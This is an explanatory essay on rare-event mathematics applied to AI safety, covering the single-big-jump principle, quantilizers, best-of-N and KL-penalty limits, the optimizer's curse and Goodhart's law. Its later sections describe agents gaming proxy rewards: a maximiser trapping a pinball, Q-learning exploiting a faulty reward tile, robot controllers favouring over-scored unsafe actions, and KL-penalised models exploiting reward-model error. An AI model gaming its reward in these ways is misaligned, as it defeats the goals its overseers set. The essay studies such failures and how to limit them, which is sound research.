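Suppose two independent standard normal variables add up to 8. The probability density of a pair (x, y) is proportional to e^(−(x² + y²)/2). This expression equals e^(−16) for 4 and 4, and e^(−32) for 8 and 0, so the even split is about 9 million times as likely. Given a sum of 8, each variable has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the chance that either is 7 or more is about 1 in 45,000.

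Now suppose two independent Pareto variables with index 2 add up to more than 100. Each exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 5,000. The chance that both exceed 50 is (1/2,500)², or 1 in 6.25 million. At least one value above 100 is therefore about 1,250 times as likely as two above 50. The probability that the sum exceeds 100 is 0.0002085. In 96% of those cases one variable is above 100, and the other is usually ordinary, with a median of about 1.4.

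This is the **principle of a single big jump**. For n independent copies of a suitable heavy-tailed variable,

Pr(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n · Pr(X > x)

when x is large. A lemma in *The principle of a single big jump* extends this to variables with tails of different sizes, whose probabilities simply add up. For the two Pareto variables, the approximation gives 0.0002, which is close to the exact answer. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) uses the name "catastrophe principle": if heavy-tailed variables have a surprisingly high average, the likeliest explanation is that one of them is very large.

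Cramér's theorem is of little use when the tail is heavy, because E(e^(λX)) is infinite for every positive λ. The maximum in the formula is then at λ = 0, and the rate is zero. This happens because moving a tiny amount of probability to an enormous value can raise the mean by any amount while adding almost nothing to the divergence. No tilted distribution describes the successes. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) notes that the extra amount may all go to a single variable, which is known as condensation.

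A thousand draws from a Pareto distribution with an index of 2 have an expected average of 2. For the average to reach 3, the total must be 1,000 higher than expected, and the chance that one of the draws adds that much is about 1,000 × 1/1,000², or 1 in 1,000. The chance that the average of the thousand dice is also 1 higher than expected is about e^(−178).

Some variables can produce both kinds of rare event. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, discuss a formula by Nagaev for variables with mean 0, a standard deviation σ and a tail that falls like a power of x:

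Pr(X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ x) ≈ Φ̄(x / σ√n) + n · Pr(X > x)

Φ̄ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the given value. The Φ̄ term accounts for collective deviations, in which all the variables contribute, and n · Pr(X > x) accounts for single large jumps. The formula requires the tail to fall somewhat faster than 1/x².

The sum of 10,000 such variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a probability of 1/x⁴ of exceeding any large x, has a standard deviation of 100. The sum is about 80 times as likely to reach 400 through many small deviations as through one large one. At 500, many small deviations are less than twice as likely, and at 600, one large deviation is nearly 80 times as likely. Berger and colleagues work out where the more likely explanation changes, and point out that both explanations can contribute equally.

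Whether the tails are heavy or light doesn't always determine how two variables share a very large sum. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes a division in which one of two heavy-tailed variables accounts for nearly all of the sum, while two light-tailed variables contribute equally. Exponential variables are light-tailed, but every split of their sum is equally likely, because their joint density, e^(−x) · e^(−y), depends only on the sum.

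When two variables have a fixed sum, even splits are the most likely if the logarithm of the density curves downwards, as it does for a normal variable, and uneven splits are if it curves upwards. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that a single big jump can occur even with light tails. For example, multiplying the density of the Pareto variable by e^(−x) and rescaling it makes the tail light. For any fixed sum, the new factors multiply to the same number however the variables split it, so each split has the same probability as before, and one variable still accounts for nearly all of the sum.

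### Quick steps or a passing fire engine

In a rescue, somebody has to see the smoke, call for help and give the right address, and then a crew has to drive there and find the right room. Suppose there are 25 steps like these, with independent, normally distributed durations that have a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 12 seconds. The rescue takes 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute.

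Suppose also that a freak event, such as a fire engine passing the building at the right moment, has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the woman out before any of the deadlines below. These numbers are invented too.

| Deadline | Average time saved per step | Chance that quick steps meet it | Share of successes due to the freak event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 7.2 seconds | 1,350 in a million | 0.07% |
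| 21 minutes | 9.6 seconds | 32 in a million | 3% |
| 20 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.29 in a million | 78% |
| 19 minutes | 14.4 seconds | 0.001 in a million | 99.9% |

Cutting the deadline from 21 minutes to 20 changes the usual explanation for a success from many small savings to one freak event. The chance of enough small savings falls to about a hundredth of what it was, while the freak event is no more likely than before.

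The difference matters for safety because if the rescue succeeds through quick steps, firefighters still carry the woman out in the usual way, and the risk to her is probably similar to that in any other rescue. A freak event, such as a passing fire engine or an explosion, may have nothing in common with an ordinary rescue, and the deadline does not favour the fire engine over the explosion.

Heavy-tailed delays make a single cause more likely when a rescue is very late, since one traffic jam can add an hour. But a very early rescue needs savings at many steps, because a clear road can't save more time than the drive normally takes, and a sum of positive durations can't be tiny unless all of them are. *Tail behavior of sums and differences of log-normal random variables* (2013) gives a formula for unusually small sums of lognormal variables, which are heavy-tailed, and every variable contributes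 to the formula's exponent.

To tell which explanation applies to a real rescue, you would need to know how much the duration of each step varies, how much time any one step could save, how likely the freak events are, and whether the steps tend to be quick on the same night. The last is easy to overlook. If every pair of steps has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because everything goes faster on a quiet night, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1 minute to 1.84. The chance that quick steps meet the 20-minute deadline then rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to 1 in 300, and the freak event's share of successes drops from 78% to 0.03%.

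Records of a few hundred ordinary rescues could show how much the steps vary and whether they vary together, but they would almost certainly contain no one-in-a-million events. A simulation can make rare results common through importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution and corrects for the change, but it can't produce a gas explosion if the model doesn't include a gas main.

### When no single route dominates

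The theorems describe the limit as the number of variables, or the size of the sum, grows. Large deviations estimates are accurate on a logarithmic scale (Touchette, *A basic introduction to large deviations*, 2011). For the 1,000 dice, a more exact calculation gives about e^(−182) instead of e^(−178), a small change in the exponent that makes the event roughly 40 times less likely. For ten dice, the estimate for an average of at least 4.5 is e^(−1.78), or 17%, while the true probability is 3.9%.

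A rare result may also have two routes that are about equally likely. Burenev and colleagues consider the sum of a fair coin flip, worth +1 or −1, and the average of n standard normal variables. When n is large, the sum is rarely near 0. This requires either a coin worth +1 and an average near −1, or a coin worth −1 and an average near +1. By symmetry, these are equally likely whatever n is. If the sum is 0.1 instead, the odds that the coin was +1 are e^(0.2n) to 1, which is about 7 to 1 when n is 10 and nearly 500 million to 1 when n is 100.

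Dependence between the variables can change the answer. If two heavy-tailed variables always take the same value, a large sum means that both are large. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) investigates to what extent large sums still come from a single big jump when the variables are dependent. It cites work by others showing that many kinds of behaviour occur naturally, and adds an example in which only a fraction of very large sums come from a single jump.

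The answer also depends on how large each jump can be. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) studies sums in which several large values must combine to reach the target, and shows that for long sums a fixed number of these jumps produces the result. If a rescue became five minutes faster this way, and skipping a step saved one minute, you would expect five skipped steps.

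But real processes often have too few steps for such a clear answer. If each of the rescue's 25 independent steps has a 1% chance of taking no time, perhaps because a door is already open, the rescue now meets the 20-minute deadline about 72 times in a million.

| Steps skipped | Share of successful rescues |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 or more | 3% |

In most successful rescues, the rescuers skip a few steps and finish the others slightly faster than usual. Even the most common number of skipped steps accounts for less than half of all successes.

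## How far can stronger selection raise the chance of disaster?

Some selection rules limit how much they can raise the chance of a disaster, whether it comes about through many small steps or one freak event. The Outcome Pump has such a limit by accident, because it sometimes breaks down, while the quantilizer was designed to have one. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at MIRI, to let an AI system pursue a goal without looking for the most extreme way to achieve it.

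### How a quantilizer limits harm

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring fraction q of its base distribution and draws from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes what people do, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates them.

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The surviving actions have a total base probability of q, so dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1. An action inside the top fraction ends up with probability D(a)/q and an action below it with probability 0. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is no more than D(a)/q. So for every action,

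Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves as a lemma that a q-quantilizer takes each action with at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. If costs are never negative, multiplying both sides of this inequality by the action's cost and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. By MIRI's account of Taylor's result, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If a disaster costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. A disaster with base probability p therefore has a probability of at most p/q under the quantilizer, and you don't need to know which actions cause the disaster to apply this bound.

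Best-of-N has almost the same limit. It can return a disaster only if at least one of its N samples is a disaster, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is never more than Np. For a disaster with a base probability of one in a million, the limits are:

| 1/q or N | Quantilizer, at most | Best-of-N, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
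| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63.2% |

Under either rule, selection must be roughly as strong as the disaster is rare before the disaster becomes likely.

These limits are worst cases. The quantilizer reaches p/q only if every disaster ranks within the top q, and best-of-N reaches its limit only if every disaster outscores everything else. If the score is unrelated to harm, disasters make up the same share of every part of the ranking, and their probability stays at one in a million whatever q or N is.

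Stronger selection can make disasters rarer if they score well but not best. Assuming no ties, an action that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N. For an action that outscores 90% of the base distribution, best-of-10 multiplies its probability by 3.9, but best-of-100 divides it by about 340, because a hundred samples nearly always include something better.

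### Why nothing scores better for the same guarantee

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average choice outscores 95% of the base distribution. Best-of-10 has the same cap of 10, but its average choice outscores only 91%, since it sometimes draws ten poor samples.

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that costs are never negative and that you know the base distribution's expected cost, but not which actions cause it. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and all the cost comes from that action, the expected cost rises by more than a factor of 1/q. So a rule can guarantee the limit on cost only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that cap by raising the probability of the best action to its limit,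 then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a LessWrong post, treats this as reasoning about the worst case and credits Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with working it out. A rule that always returns the same action does badly in the worst case, because that action might carry the entire hidden cost. If the action has a probability of one in a billion under the base distribution, an average cost of 1 under that distribution could mean a cost of a billion for that action. Rules that maximise a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour have the same weakness, since they also tend to settle on a single action.

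The assumption that costs are never negative is important. Carey splits an action's true performance into the score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's average performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Among the 1,000 options from the first example, a 0.1-quantilizer has an average score of 10.9. If k is 0.5, its average performance is at least 10.9 − 5 = 5.9. Imitation guarantees only 0.59, and a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only −31, because its higher average score of 19 doesn't make up for a possible average hidden loss of 50.

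If the hidden part can be as high as +c, good side effects in the base distribution might offset serious harm in the average, and the quantilizer might select the harm without the good side effects. This increases the possible loss by up to (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.1, k = 1 and c = 2, the hidden loss could average 28 instead of 10.

Carey also finds cases where a quantilizer isn't the best choice. If hidden losses have a maximum but hidden gains don't, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a maximum, only imitation gives any guarantee. The theorem therefore offers no protection when an agent's actions might have enormous unseen benefits as well as unseen harms.

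### The same budget in KL divergence

Engineers often limit selection by KL divergence instead of capping each probability. For example, when they fine-tune a language model to earn a reward, they commonly subtract a penalty for diverging from the original model. A KL limit protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does.

Suppose the divergence budget is 10 nats and a disaster has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer multiplies every surviving probability by 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q). The smallest q within the budget is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,026, so the disaster's probability is at most 22,026 / 1,000,000, or 2.2%.

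Best-of-N has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N when there are no ties. The largest N within the budget is 59,873, at which the probability of disaster can be as high as 5.8%.

For an arbitrary policy, let r be the probability of disaster. Grouping all outcomes into "disaster" and "no disaster" can't increase the divergence, so any policy within the budget must satisfy

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ≤ 10

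If r is 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × log(760,000), or 10.29, and the second is 0.24 × log(0.24), or −0.34. The total is 9.95, just within the budget. If r is 0.77, the total is 10.10, which exceeds the budget. The maximum chance of disaster is about 76%, and a policy reaches it by causing the disaster 76% of the time and otherwise following the base distribution.

| Budget | Quantilizer, at most | Best-of-N, at most | Any policy, at most |
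|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.015% | 0.040% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 5.8% | 76% |

The difference arises because the divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, and the natural logarithm of a million is only 13.8. Making a one-in-a-million event certain therefore takes a divergence of 13.8 nats. With one nat, an arbitrary policy can make the event happen almost a tenth of the time, provided it changes little else.

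Ordinary training with a KL penalty could produce this worst case. The policy that best trades off reward against the penalty multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the reward, as with the loaded dice. If the disaster earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, multiplying the disaster's weight by about e^15 produces the 76% policy. A quantilizer, by contrast, ignores how far the disaster outscores the other actions in the top fraction. If many harmless actions earned at least as much reward as the disaster, the exponential rule would favour it no more than them.

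### Whose behaviour is the starting point?

The guarantees compare a quantilizer with its base distribution, so they help little if the base distribution is dangerous or useless. Suppose a robot has to make coffee. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands and only one in a trillion makes coffee, q has to be about one in a trillion, and the guarantee then allows the chance of disaster to rise by a factor of up to a trillion. But if the base distribution comes from people who operate the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always makes coffee, and a disaster that one operator in a million would cause has a probability of at most 4 in a million.

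*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that decision-makers tend to seek power if changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. One of the decision rules it analyses is a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. That distribution gives a strange way of seizing power the same weight as any ordinary action, whereas a distribution based on human behaviour gives it much less. The argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to quantilizers that imitate people.

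Another worry is that an AI system satisfied with a good enough result might build a maximiser to do the work, since a maximiser's results are certainly good enough. MIRI replies that building a maximiser needn't be an effective way to quantilize. If people would rarely build one, a quantilizer would rarely do so either. With the numbers above, if one in a million human plans involves building a maximiser, at most 4 in a million of the quantilizer's plans do.

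In practice, the base distribution would probably be a model trained to imitate people. The limit then applies to the model's probability of disaster. If people cause a disaster once in a billion attempts but the model does so once in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer can cause it once in 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 times as often as people do. Such an error would be very hard to notice from samples of the model's ordinary behaviour.

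### When decisions repeat

Taylor's limit applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one step at a time, each step can become 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten steps can become 10 billion times as likely. A sequence with a base probability of one in a trillion could then happen 1% of the time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

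The factors multiply only if the harm requires all of several unlikely steps, such as finding a password, disabling an alarm and then transferring money. If each step does harm on its own, whatever happened before, the harms add up. Ten steps then cause at most ten times as much expected harm as they would under the base distribution.

Choosing among complete plans would bring the cap back to 10, but it would require planning everything in advance. Alternatively, the quantilizer could select less strongly at each step. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, it would need q = 0.79 each time, which means discarding only the worst 21% of actions.

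Choosing the best of ten complete responses from a language model can make a given response at most 10 times more likely. But a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and drawing each of 500 tokens from the top half of the options could make a response about 10^150 times more likely.

Even choosing among complete plans can fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that sometimes observe the wrong reward. Many policies might get their high rewards from the same faulty state. If so, an agent that chooses randomly among the best policies will still end up relying on that state. They propose grouping policies by the states that supply their rewards, so that the agent samples from different sources of reward.

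A more general approach limits how often the agent visits each state relative to a reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour. Suppose the hidden harm depends only on the current state, and the reference policy's average harm over time is known. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the state with the largest ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference policy's. The agent can therefore choose the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty proportional to that ratio. If a person spends 0.1% of the time in a dangerous state and the largest ratio is 10, the agent spends at most 1% of its time there, however many steps it takes.

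When there are finitely many states and the agent knows how its actions affect them, an algorithm can find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. But this version misses harms that depend on a combination of steps unless each state's description includes the relevant history, which can make the number of states enormous.

### Choosing q badly

In the example with 1,000 options, q can be too large or too small. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer misses the goal 80% of the time, because only 100 of the best 500 options reach it. With q = 0.001, it always returns the disaster. The guarantee allows this, because at that q a disaster with a 0.1% chance can become 1,000 times more likely.

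No value of q works if every high-scoring action is harmful, which can happen when heavy-tailed errors account for all the highest scores. A quantilizer can then only choose between harmful actions and mediocre ones, so improving the score would help more than adjusting q.

Another rule is to choose at random among all actions that score within, for example, 10% of the best. This avoids mediocre actions but can make harmful ones more likely. Among the 1,000 options, the disaster scores highest and nothing else comes within 10% of it, so this rule would always choose it.

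It may be easier to change the task so that safe actions can get the highest score. Suppose an AI system gets full marks for making one paperclip and no extra credit for a second. If it has wire and simple tools, it can get full marks in many harmless ways, and these can easily outnumber the harmful ones.

### Is it just a maximiser with less to say?

Another objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose a computer generates a fixed list of random plans, and you want one in the top 1/1,024. You would expect to find one after about 1,024 entries, and writing down its position takes about 10 bits. A maximiser with slightly more than 10 bits can therefore usually do at least as well as the quantilizer.

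The argument also works in reverse. If the base distribution generates plans from random bits, a plan that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of about 1 in 1,024. The best such plan fills the top 1/1,024 of the distribution unless other plans score at least as well. The two methods therefore perform equally well, give or take a fixed number of bits. According to the objection, a quantilizer is thus no improvement on restricting an AI system's output, an idea that safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

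But a fixed number of bits can make a large difference to safety. Twenty extra bits multiply the number of available plans by about a million, which could make a one-in-a-million disaster likely. The second half of the argument also depends on a base distribution that favours plans with short descriptions. A short computer program might have a high probability under that distribution even if no person would run it.

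The comparison is less worrying when the base distribution consists of human plans. A maximiser that uses 10 bits of selection picks the best of 1,024 plans sampled from people. If one human plan in a million is disastrous, it chooses a disaster at most about 0.1% of the time. The objection still shows that a small q isn't safe in itself.

### Early experiments

Everitt and colleagues calculate how well random selection works when a fraction f of the states report false rewards. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √f, and stays there. They assume that at least a fraction √f of the states meet this threshold.

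If 0.1% of the states are faulty, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 3.2% of the states qualify. The chance of picking a faulty state is therefore at most 0.1 / 3.2, or about 3.2%, the p/q limit. The average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with a perfect agent. Under the same conditions, a reward maximiser can lose almost all of the true reward.

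They also tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One or more goal tiles gave 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run reward of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

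| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilising agents did much better when there were several goal tiles, as the theory predicts, because the faulty tile was then a smaller share of the high-reward tiles. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit only that tile and the faulty one, so a fair draw between them should give an average of 0.45 at every threshold. The actual results fall well short of that at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

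Softmax did badly even though it also chooses at random. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a faulty one. Random actions then usually lead to the faulty state, whereas an agent that chooses at random between the two high-reward states picks the good one half the time.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, giving the agents a proxy score that differed from what he wanted:

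- In Mountain Car, the car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. The maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot had to travel forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The maximising agent leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey's true score penalised.

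The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximising agents in all three tasks. But simple imitation also avoids most of these failures, and the quantilizers clearly beat it only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers with larger values of q hardly improved on imitation in that task, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates those results. The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, yet the best results came from Hopper. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution in the theorem. Even a perfect guarantee wouldn't have ensured that they beat imitation, because it concerns the worst possible hidden cost, and the actual cost may be much milder.

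### Softer selection in current models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. With a language model, one can approximate a quantilizer without special training by sampling many responses and choosing at random from the best tenth. It is harder to find a base distribution that is safe enough and to stop the factors from multiplying over a long task.

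Recent research has mostly looked for gentler versions of best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how the true reward changes as selection for a proxy grows stronger. Under its assumptions, the average true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the average is highest at the turning point, and the paper develops methods for choosing a selection strength near that point. But a policy with a high average reward can still cause a rare disaster.

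*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the weights in a mixture of models to get the highest true reward, and notes that the best weights can be infinite. When they are, tuning pushes the mixture towards always giving the same output. If the tuning data contained no rare disasters, it would provide no reason to stop sooner.

Another approach changes the scores but not the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-N is vulnerable when the scoring model is accurate only for typical responses, so it lowers the scores of responses that look uncertain and tests this on three sets of reasoning problems. The p/q and Np limits assume that, in the worst case, a disastrous response ranks at the top. The penalty can prevent this if it works on that response.

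*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests best-of-N on models that control robots using images and written instructions. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. The paper also tests soft best-of-N, which chooses at random among the samples but gives higher-scoring ones more weight. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3%. With 75 samples, the better soft settings improved on this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both completion and safety under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls soft best-of-N a modest mitigation.

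The mathematical limits barely constrain a failure this common. Even if the robot made only one choice per task, best-of-75 could in theory raise a 10.3% violation rate to 99.97%. Soft best-of-N has the same upper limit, because it can also return a violation only if it samples one. Whether selection makes the robot safer therefore depends on how well the scores identify unsafe actions.

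## Does selecting for a flawed score yield real value or mere error?

Almost every score contains some error, and a process that selects for the score also selects for the error. As before, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the error. An option can score highly because its true value is high, because its error is large and positive, or both. The most likely reason depends on how rare large values of V and X are, and on whether V and X are related.

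### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates their values with independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 with ten projects. These examples come from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who called this effect the **optimiser's curse**.

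*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate can't turn out better than estimated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The disappointment, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option, which averages zero.

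The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.22, and if they are 3 apart it practically disappears. Shared errors also matter less, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect the choice.

Selection also favours options with noisier estimates. Suppose there are 100 worthless projects, and the errors in their estimated value have a standard deviation of 1 for 90 of them and 2 for the other ten. One of those ten will have the highest estimate about two-thirds of the time. People usually know less about untested plans than about familiar ones, so their estimates for untested plans are noisier, and selection favours those plans even when they are no better.

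Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what you believed beforehand. If true values and errors are both normal with the same spread, this means halving each estimate's distance from the average. The option with the highest corrected estimate will then not disappoint on average. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The choice of distributions matters because halving is badly wrong if the errors have a heavy tail.

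### What a score of 10 is worth

Suppose each option's score is its true value V plus an independent error X, where V is standard normal, and a process keeps only the options that score at least 10. If X is also standard normal, the true value and the error of the surviving options both average 5.10. If X instead has a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, so that it exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, the average true value is 0.21 and the average error is about 19.6.

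The difference comes from the most likely way to reach 10. As before, two normal variables are most likely to share a large sum equally. A Pareto error X reaches 10 alone once in 100 tries, whereas V and X both exceed 5 only about once in 87 million. The error therefore supplies nearly all of the excess. A slightly higher V still helps a little, because raising V from 0 to 1 lowers the required error from 10 to 9, which is 23% more likely.

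This table gives the average true value of the survivors for three kinds of error. Without selection the average is 0.

| Threshold for U | Normal error | Exponential error, mean 1 | Pareto error, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The same threshold can keep very different shares of the options. With normal errors, about one option in 1.3 trillion scores 10 or more, but with Pareto errors one in 97 does. If we also kept one option in 97 with normal errors, the threshold would be about 3.3 and the options kept would have an average true value of about 1.9, which is still nine times the average with Pareto errors.

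**Goodhart's law** is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further selection is useless, as with the exponential error above a threshold of about 5, and strong when further selection does harm. In one case they study, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the items that pass it first rises and then falls sharply, back to what it would be without selection.

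Among options that pass the threshold, true value can become negatively correlated with the score. With the Pareto error above and a threshold of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and errors that large average 20. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those average 18. When they pass, the worse option therefore scores 20 on average and the better one 19.

Even a high correlation between score and value before selection may not make strong selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule assumes that the true value is bounded and the errors follow a power law. When they also gave the true value a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, selection in one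 calculation became harmful only at about the top one in 4 million. If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, high scores remain a good sign however strong the selection.

### The theorems on conditioning

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the results for normal and Pareto errors. Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
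- V has a finite mean.
- X is **subexponential**, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent copies of X is about twice as likely to exceed x as one copy is.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, the average of V given U ≥ t approaches the ordinary average of V as t grows. The proof relies on the tail of the error X becoming flatter. At a threshold of 1,000, raising V by 10 makes it only about 2% more likely that a Pareto error is large enough to reach the threshold, so conditioning hardly changes the distribution of V within its usual range. Values of V outside that range are too rare to affect the limit.

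Theorem 6 also assumes independence, and requires V to have a finite mean and no upper limit. The error X must have a tail so thin that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. The average V among options that pass the threshold then grows without limit as the threshold rises. This is because, for any value c, options worth more than c + 1 can pass with an error at least 1 smaller than options worth less than c need. As the threshold rises, that advantage eventually outweighs any initial shortage of the better options.

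Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem. They are light-tailed, but Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) stays at 0.37 when the mean is 1. Each extra unit of true value therefore multiplies an option's chance of passing by 2.7 at every high threshold, so the average in the table stops rising at 1.

### The theorems on training with a KL penalty

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, the reward U often comes from a **reward model**, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. The optimal policy P maximises E(U) − β·D(P‖Q), where Q is the original model's distribution and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers intend the penalty to keep the model close to responses for which the reward is accurate.

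Theorem 1 says that this protection fails when the rewards under Q are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. For any target, however high, some distribution has an average reward above the target and a divergence from Q as close to zero as you like. The proof raises the probability of exceeding some large t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For the Pareto variable above, with c = 10:

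| t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance after | Gain in average reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 nats |

If the extreme rewards are pure error, true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the original model almost all the time.

Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for light tails, where a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in the average. The gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a normal variable with standard deviation σ, a divergence of D nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2D).

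Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. It assumes that generating a token only appends it to the text so far and that the reward depends only on the finished text. One can then reweight complete responses as in Theorem 1 and choose next-token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution.

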